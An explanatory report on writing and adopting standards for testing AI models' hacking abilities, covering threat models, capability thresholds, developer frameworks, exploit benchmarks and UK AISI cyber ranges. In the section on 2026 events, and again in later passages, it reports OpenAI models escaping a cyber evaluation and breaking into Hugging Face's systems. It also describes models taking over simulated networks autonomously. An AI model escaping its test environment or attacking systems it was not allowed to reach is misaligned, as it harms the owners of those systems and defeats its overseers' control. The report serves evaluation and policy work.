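# How standards for testing AI models' hacking skills are written and adopted

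## What an evaluation standard for hacking skills contains

An evaluation standard for hacking skills is an agreed written rule for testing how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It sets what testers measure, how they run and score the test, and how they report or use the result. Such rules matter most for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some can now attack a simulated company network from start to finish without human help. Developers, governments and specialist firms all test models' hacking skills, but no single standard binds them. The American testing process was still largely ad hoc in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

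### What happens in a cyber test

A language model by itself only produces text, so it has to work as an agent to attack a computer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools and lets it choose its own actions toward a goal. In a hacking test, the model usually writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This loop stops when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget, which testers count in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

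The simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, where the agent must break into something to find a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network with planted weaknesses. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the agent a goal on this kind of network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works alone over many steps. One UK AISI range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of a whole corporate network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of them.

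Hacking tests measure skills that both attackers and defenders use. An agent that discovers an unknown flaw in a database has done the same work whether someone then patches the flaw or uses it to steal records. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) gave a US House subcommittee examples of both uses. In a 2024 government challenge, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to stealing its data. Sometimes a single test demonstrates an attack and also helps defenders. In trials for *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the testing firm Irregular that sets models against real systems, a model combined several flaws in a mobile device to reach private information. Irregular is now reporting its first findings to the affected vendors.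 Whether a developer should withhold a high-scoring model therefore depends on who would get it and how much defenders would lose without it, as well as on its score.

### Who tests and who writes the rules

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes technical guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified evaluations of their models. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI". NIST's page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Security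 Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, leads the work on a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) approve technical standards by consensus, and these two run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI test their own models, and six developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole directs. Independent evaluators such as Irregular and the research group METR test other organisations' models.

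### The parts of a standard

UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens for each task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the institute's narrow test suite. This statement contains most of what a standard needs, but two parts are missing.

The ability that testers are trying to measure, which they call the "construct", is the length of cyber task that the model can finish alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators define the construct precisely before they run anything, list what it leaves out, and measure its components separately. For example, "can take over a small office network from one compromised laptop, with no human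 help" is precise enough to use, or at least to debate, while "good at hacking" is too vague.

If the standard is about danger, the definition also has to start from a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, by what steps, and what the AI model would add. Without one, a score only measures how well the model solves puzzles. For hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has the developer identify ways the model could cause harm, derive stand-in tasks from them, set the test conditions, and only then connect the results to a claim that the risk is acceptable.

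An evaluation standard specifies the tasks a model will attempt, either by listing exact tasks or by describing a type of task. Exact tasks make scores easy to compare, but once they are public they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score higher than it would on problems it had never seen. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* traces a progression from multiple-choice questions, to competition puzzles that were harder but often unrealistic, to complex tests of particular abilities such as exploiting a vulnerability.

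Running rules cover the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, and how much effort testers may put into drawing out the model's best performance (elicitation). UK AISI held the budget at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and conceded that this understates what frontier models can do. For the capture-the-flag scores that included Mythos Preview, it averaged results over five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, a budget 20 times as large. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees two scores without their budgets can't tell whether the higher one came from a better model or a larger budget.

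Scoring turns what the agent did into a number. A puzzle is simple to score because the agent either finds the string or does not. A 32-step attack is harder to score because an agent can get most of the way and the steps differ in difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* therefore extends a difficulty score for single tasks to whole multi-stage operations. The 80% in the British result is also part of scoring. The institute uses that success rate to determine the length of task a model can handle.

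The first part of a standard missing from UK AISI's measurement is a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which a stated consequence follows. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) uses thresholds to mark the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. UK AISI attached no consequence to its sixteen-minute result, and the 80% figure is not a capability threshold either.

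The report states the result, its conditions and its limits, and the standard must also specify who may read it. Examples of such reporting are the British proviso about similar tasks and UK AISI's admission that its ranges lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off alerts. Without the second caveat, a reader could assume that a model that broke into an undefended network could also break into a bank.

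The other missing part is a body that checks compliance. Standards specialists call this checking "conformity assessment". Circular A-119, the White House budget office's policy on how US agencies use standards, defines the term to include a supplier's own declaration, testing, certification, and accreditation of the organizations that do the checking (OMB, 2016). A developer that tests its own model and publishes the score has made a supplier's declaration, however good the test is.

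Few existing documents contain all seven parts. The draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. It covers method but sets no cyber threshold. The international guide excludes the interpretation of results and tests of agents, though many of its practices also apply to agent tests. The exclusion of agents is a large gap for hacking, because the most important hacking tests are tests of agents.

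### From common practice to law

People use the word "standard" for texts that vary widely in how binding they are. The weakest form is common practice, which testers follow because their peers do, though nothing obliges them to. For example, every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and the Forum sees an "emerging industry consensus" on the core cyber thresholds.

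A published guideline is a public description of evaluation practice that developers and evaluators can follow voluntarily. One example is NIST's draft, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI based it partly on its experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers, released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST wrote that consistent practices in the field "are only beginning to emerge".

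Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, follows ISO and IEC in defining a standard as a document for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. OMB sets five conditions for a body that writes consensus standards. Its process must be open to interested parties, balanced so that no single interest dominates, and fair in how it handles objections; it must allow appeals; and it must reach consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. A text that six large developers agreed among themselves would fail the balance condition, however good it was. OMB calls a standard that the government writes for its own use a "government-unique standard". US agencies must prefer consensus standards to these unless that would be unlawful or impractical, but they may write their own where no suitable consensus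 standard exists. Agencies currently rely mostly on this last exception for tests of AI hacking.

A legal requirement is a rule imposed by a law or regulation. Lane notes that standards in the United States are voluntary unless regulation makes them compulsory. Contracts fall in between, because a company can refuse to sign one but must fulfill it after signing. These categories don't rank tests by quality, since a law can be based on a bad test.

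One rule can pass through all these forms. For example, the rule that testers must describe a run in enough detail for someone else to repeat it is already a practice at UK AISI, for instance, which prints the number of attempts and the token limit beside its scores. The rule also exists as a guideline. NIST's draft is meant to support reproducible evaluations. Under the July 2026 guide of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on NIST's, evaluators who adjust their procedure along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

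The next step would be to take the rule to a formal standards body. NIST's AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the institute, has a task group on a "zero draft" for AI testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A zero draft is a preliminary text that standards bodies can start from. If a standards body approved the rule through an open process, it would become a consensus standard, which a regulator could then cite and make binding.

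In Europe, legal pressure to make evaluations reproducible has come before the technical standards that would define how much detail is enough in a cyber evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires reproducible evaluations. Formal standards bodies have yet to catch up, and Lane quotes NIST's observation that relatively few SC 42 projects have been about measurement.

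### Signs that a standard is in use

An announcement is poor evidence that a standard has been adopted, meaning that bodies other than its author use it. On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would begin using the framework. The framework may have been finished, but outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether anyone was using it.

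Under OMB's stricter meaning of "use", an agency uses a standard when it writes the standard into purchasing, regulation or other work that serves its mission. Lane mentions signs of use that an outsider can count, such as citations in regulation, laboratories accredited to run a test procedure, and products certified against it. Because the field is so young, a reader will often have to rely on weaker signs. One is a developer's published report that names the version of the standard it followed and gives the budget and number of attempts that the standard calls for. Another is a published result from a tester who ran the standard but had no part in writing it. The best sign is a decision that changed because of a result, such as a delayed release or an added safeguard.

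By these measures, NIST's work shows early signs of adoption. Evaluators from other governments built on NIST AI 800-2 within six months of the draft's release. According to NIST, CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. The memorandum is stronger evidence of adoption than a favorable comment on a draft, but weaker than a clause in a signed contract. Slow uptake is harder to interpret. Lane points out that a standard may go unused because people have not heard of it or because it does not suit its purpose, and these problems call for opposite remedies.

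### The events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the classified benchmark (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July OpenAI models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*). Other developers disclosed their own test incidents in the following weeks. In October two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, *Senators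 press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). Congress also had bills on testing frontier models before it through the autumn.

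## Deciding which abilities matter and where to set the threshold

Before choosing a hacking test, the people writing a standard have to decide what it should warn about. They first write a threat model and find the step of the attack where an AI model would help most. They then turn that step into an ability that testers can measure, set a threshold, and decide what happens if a model reaches it. An early mistake carries through to the later steps, because even a very careful test is no use if it measures the wrong ability.

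### From a threat to a pass mark

In its February 2026 report on advanced cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Developers can identify these outcomes from past disasters like the NotPetya malware, expert surveys and workshops. Each outcome then needs a scenario that names the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Security specialists call the stages a "kill chain" and already have catalogues of them that drafters can use. The scenario should also state its assumptions, especially how skilled the attacker is and what tools and resources the attack takes.

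Suppose three criminals with ordinary computer skills want to extort money from hospitals. They can buy a stolen staff password and rent software that locks up files, but they can't get from one staff account to the server that holds the hospital's backups. That takes a skilled intruder, and as long as the backups are safe, the hospital can restore its files and refuse to pay.

A model would help most with the step they can't manage, which is the bottleneck. The Forum lists tasks that are often bottlenecks: planning an attack, finding a flaw that nobody knew about (a "zero-day"), writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a network, and attacking a well-defended target alone. Testers should check whether the model does these significantly better than other available resources. For the hospital gang, only gaining higher privileges matters much. Testing how well a model writes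 malware would reveal little about the danger, since the gang already rents its malware.

The drafter then has to turn the bottleneck into a test that testers can run. For the hospital case, the threshold could read: "starting from one ordinary staff account on a simulated network of 40 machines that lack only the last month's security updates, the model takes control of the backup server without human help." A drafter could instead set the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but the Forum warns that more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. A threshold on risk itself would be the most direct, but risk is the hardest to estimate. Most developers have compromised by setting thresholds on ability. The Forum suggests that computing power could still be used to decide which models need testing.

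The drafters then set the threshold. Suppose the gang can afford ten passwords a year, each for a different hospital, and the drafters will tolerate at most an even chance that it succeeds at least once. If the model succeeds with probability p on each network, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10. Setting this to one half gives p ≈ 0.067, so any model that scores about 7% or higher triggers the consequence. Drafters who had chosen 50% because it seemed to indicate competence would have cleared a model that scored 40%, and a gang using that model would succeed at least once in 99 years out of 100. The threshold also depends heavily on the threat model, and would fall to 0.7% if the gang could afford a hundred passwords a year.

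The drafters must also decide what happens when the evidence is limited. A model that fails 20 runs out of 20 may still be above the threshold, because a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has about a 25% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Testers need 44 runs without a success to bring that chance below 5%.

Full assessments cost a lot, so developers often screen first. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three methods of increasing effort. Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, they can test it on the main bottlenecks in an attack. If it gets past all of them, they can simulate a large part of the attack, for example by having novices attempt it with and without the model. In practice, developers often run these methods side by side.

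The last step is to decide what happens when a model reaches the threshold. In the hospital case, the developer might have to block requests for help moving through a network, except from vetted security teams, until outside testers report that they can't get around the block.

### The thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to the Forum, its members' frameworks typically contain versions of two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus, but concedes that developers still have to judge for themselves how much help is "significant" and have little agreement on what counts as a well-defended target.

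Of the three, OpenAI sets the most specific thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

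A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed it. Experts can then probe further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might get the model to do. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company has sometimes treated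 a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

The two OpenAI documents also show that a threshold can be only loosely connected to its threat model. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Yet both describe the top cyber tier in almost the same words. A threat model based on a $1 billion loss should lead to a lower threshold than one based on a loss a hundred times as large, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have derived the wording from the size of the harm.

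Critics had found other weaknesses by then. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. It also criticized OpenAI for saying little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic has moved away from thresholds of this kind. The Forum's table of members' thresholds, correct as of January 2026, lists Anthropic's cyber entry as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering chains of zero-days. Anthropic replaced the underlying policy on February 24, eleven days after the Forum's report came out. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned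 AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but no separate threshold for hacking, though Anthropic handles the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

Even for the thresholds it lists, Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached them. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic has also softened the consequences of reaching a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the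 least careful ones set the pace. That may well be right, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check.

Google DeepMind's wording is the shortest. As the Forum recorded it in January, a model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This is close to what people worry about, but it doesn't specify a task, target or type of attacker. Testers can't test models against it until someone estimates how many attacks would happen with and without the model, and how much damage each would do.

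### Two models held back for their hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It seems to have based this decision on judgement, not on a published cyber threshold. In its policy update that month, Anthropic (2026) had made clear that it remains free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it sees fit, even where its policy does not require them.

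Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence found that the jump was real but uneven. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, while its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Nearly every member of the Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, but Mythos Preview might not have crossed a threshold based on discovery alone. It would probably have crossed one based on exploitation. The seven-month lead also gives a rough idea of how much time a restricted release can provide for fixing flaws. If the trend held, other models would reach the same level in about that time, and software with unfixed flaws would then be exposed.

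Someone drafting a standard could copy Glasswing's approach of giving defenders the model first. They would have to find the threshold for doing so elsewhere, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the decision what score would have led to an ordinary release.

For OpenAI's Astra model, the threshold for action was written down. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise between August and November 2025, and that the company was planning as though each new model could be High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that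 did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model broadly two days later, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with other defenders to get access later.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold delayed Astra but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, partly because of the separate break-in at Hugging Face. The 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI wrote them itself within weeks, with a finished model waiting. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI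 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. A standard that sets a threshold should specify the matching safeguards at the same time, before any product depends on them.

The Astra case also shows how much a precise-looking threshold leaves to judgement. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that the model could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath, and could turn an ordinary account on a hardened operating system into one with full control. OpenAI decides whether these results amount to "many" critical systems and to flaws "of all severity levels". Its plain-language summary also describes a model that works without "a person guiding each step", a weaker condition than the formal definition's "without human intervention".

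### The main choices

Four choices account for most of the differences between thresholds.

**Help to novices or autonomous attack.** Help to novices matters because it could multiply the number of attackers. Measuring it properly takes a trial in which some human volunteers have the model and others have only ordinary tools, and such trials are slow. Testing for autonomous attack needs no volunteers, and it also covers models that attack without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A model that can run a whole attack alone can presumably run it for a novice too. But a model can become useful to novices before it reaches an autonomy threshold. One that gets stuck once in every attack will fail the test, yet it may be all the help a patient beginner needs. Neither threshold deals well with highly skilled state hackers. According to the Forum, most frameworks leave them out,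 although they may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its top tier also covers help to well-resourced experts.

**A threshold can measure a model's absolute ability or its gain over existing tools.** Amazon counts only help that goes beyond other publicly available research and tools. The argument for this is that withholding a model protects nobody if it adds nothing to what anyone can download. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any one step crossing the threshold. A baseline with a fixed date avoids this. OpenAI compares help with biological weapons to the tools of 2021, although its cyber wording has no such date. Absolute ability is easier for two testers to agree on, because they need only the model and the test. A shared standard would probably work better with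 an absolute threshold, with existing tools considered only when deciding which safeguards a model needs after crossing it. OpenAI does something like this. If a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it says so publicly, and its safeguards remain stricter than the rival's.

**Offence alone or the net effect with defence.** The Forum tells developers to weigh the benefits to defenders, which is reasonable because the same skill finds flaws for both sides. But the net effect depends on who gets access to the model and how fast they patch. One of Meta's thresholds covers the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Under that wording, a model could be above the threshold this year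 and below it next year simply because defenders had become faster. Offence is the sounder basis for a threshold because testers can measure it before release. Developers can then weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding how to respond to a model that crosses the threshold, as happened with Glasswing.

**One threshold or several tiers.** Having several tiers gives a developer early warning, so it can build safeguards before it needs them. It also adds work, because each boundary needs its own tests and leads to its own arguments about which models have crossed it. Microsoft has four tiers, from low to critical. OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels in 2025 because they had played no part in how it ran its framework. A standard can do without any tier that triggers no action when a model enters it.

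### How small changes in wording move the line

The hospital threshold illustrates how much can depend on a few words. Suppose the mark stays at 7% and testers have two models. Model A works well alone. Model B often gets stuck, but does very well when a novice is there to answer its questions.

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original: no human help, network lacks the last month's updates | 12%, caught | 3%, not caught |
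| "No human help" becomes "no person guiding each step" | 14%, caught | 20%, caught |
| "Lacks the last month's updates" becomes "fully updated" | 2%, not caught | 1%, not caught |
| The model must beat the best downloadable model, which scores 11%, by 7 points | 1 point ahead, not caught | 8 points behind, not caught |

Each change could pass for a minor editorial improvement, but the changes affect which models meet the threshold. The second wording catches the model that is more useful to the gang, which the original missed. The "fully updated" wording demands more of a model, so neither model meets the threshold, even though the gang will mostly encounter hospitals that are behind on their updates. The comparison with downloadable models lets a developer avoid the threshold by waiting for someone else to release first. Drafters can catch such effects early by scoring a few existing models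 under each candidate wording before they settle on the text.

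## Choosing the tests: puzzles, exploit benchmarks and simulated networks

A threshold is useful only if a test can show whether a model has crossed it. Testers can choose between small puzzles, collections of known software flaws, tasks that require a working exploit, challenges on real products, and simulated networks. Tests later in this list require the model to do more of the attack itself, which makes them more realistic, but they take longer to build and the model's failures are harder to explain.

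### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles use small, self-contained targets, so they cost little to run. A program can check whether the model found the hidden string, so there is little room to dispute the result.

AI companies widely adopted one public set of these puzzles, Cybench, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025). It is now mostly of historical interest. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in it. The next model to score 100% might be no better than Mythos or far better, and its Cybench score would not show which.

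UK AISI has hit the same ceiling in its own suite of narrow tasks, which test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once testers lifted the limit.

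Puzzles also leave out most of what makes an attack hard. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on why the institute was moving to simulated networks, Ghanem (2025) listed three problems with puzzles: they lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. Someone solving a puzzle also knows that there is a way in, which a real attacker never knows for certain.

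Puzzles still make a good first screen. A model that can't solve the beginners' puzzles is very unlikely to take over a network, so testers can save the expensive tests for models that solve them.

### Known software flaws

Benchmarks on known flaws use real software instead of an invented target. CyberGym, the largest of the well-known ones, covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects. At its first level, testers give the model a description of a flaw and ask it to write an input that triggers the flaw. The main check is whether the program crashes. With so many tasks, a small difference between two models' scores is less likely to be luck.

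However, crashing a program is much easier than breaking into a system. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) adds that this level does not measure whether a model can find unknown flaws, or how many false alarms it raises when it audits a whole program. depthfirst was launching a rival benchmark, but both gaps follow from the design, because the description tells the model what to look for.

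A benchmark like this also doesn't give a safe upper limit on what models can do. According to Meserole's testimony, the Berkeley team that built CyberGym used GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects in 2025. Both models are now far behind the frontier.

*BountyBench* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks, in which a model may have to detect a flaw, exploit it or patch it. Testers can therefore compare attack and defence on the same code. It has 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. These rewards give each task a dollar value that the benchmark's designers did not choose. But a reward reflects what one company was willing to pay, which can be far less than the damage an attacker could do.

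### Building a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts at the stage where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. V8 is a hard target, and the benchmark leaves its normal defences on. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the official fix and a set of tools, but no example of a working attack. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

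Lee and Brumley check each attempt for 16 abilities rather than marking it as a pass or a fail. The abilities fall into five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Programs do all the checking. To test whether a model can read memory that should be out of reach, for example, the grader places a random number there and checks whether the model's submission reports it. The number changes on each run, so a model can't pass by guessing or by printing a success message. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 898 tasks, gives a pass or a fail and uses another language model as the judge. Lee and Brumley consider such a judge too unreliable for this purpose.

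The tiers distinguished models that would have looked much more alike in a test that stopped at triggering a crash. In the May 2026 results, the eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, took control of the program's execution, and it did so on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

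By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's release announcement. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Astra's score may have dropped from 100% to 39% because it had learned about the older flaws in training, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. Testers can't tell which from the two scores alone, but they could find out by running an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, the newer flaws are harder. If it did about equally badly on both, Astra probably had help from its training data.

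ExploitBench gives the model the fix, so it measures how well the model can attack people who have not yet installed an update. The hospitals in the previous section had a similar problem because their networks lacked the last month's updates, so the 39% score is more relevant to them. The benchmark does not measure whether a model would have found the flaw unaided, or what it could do after breaking into the browser engine.

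### Real products with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber, which Irregular released in late June 2026, tests agents on real products such as phones, routers and databases. Testers give the agent a goal, such as reading a protected file, but don't plant a weakness or give hints about how to reach the goal. Every run starts from the same position with the same tools. The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it could reach only by achieving the goal.

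Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For instance, a browser on a phone has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so the testers install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got out of the browser's permitted area, even if it never reaches the goal. Few organisations could run such a test, because it requires racks of devices, reliable ways to reset them and experts to interpret the harder cases.

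Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Finding these flaws is much stronger evidence of real-world ability than a puzzle score, because they exist in products that people use.

The difficulty ratings are less convincing. With no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, so Irregular estimates it and sorts the challenges into four bands:

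| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three difficulty bands, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the estimates don't yet put challenges in the right order. For now, a standard that set its threshold at "solves Hard challenges" would rest on a label that means little. Irregular partly accounts for this by revising difficulty after the runs and advising that a model's ability be judged across the whole suite.

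FrontierCyber also changes as vendors patch their products, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. This would make the benchmark awkward to use in a standard that has to apply the same threshold the following year.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether an agent can join many steps into one attack. UK AISI's early ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and testers count the steps the agent completes.

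The institute allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its 32-step range, "The Last Ones". In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In May, a newer version of the model did better and also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the first results from the institute's hardest range to date.

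| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete solve in 10 attempts; average of 16 steps |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April | Not solved |
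| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not solved in any attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |

Failing a range doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill being tested. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so evaluators learned almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment, which the range was meant to test. Results also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens.

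Zero Energy differs from the two earlier ranges because its builders tried to make it secure. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The agent started with a network connection but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

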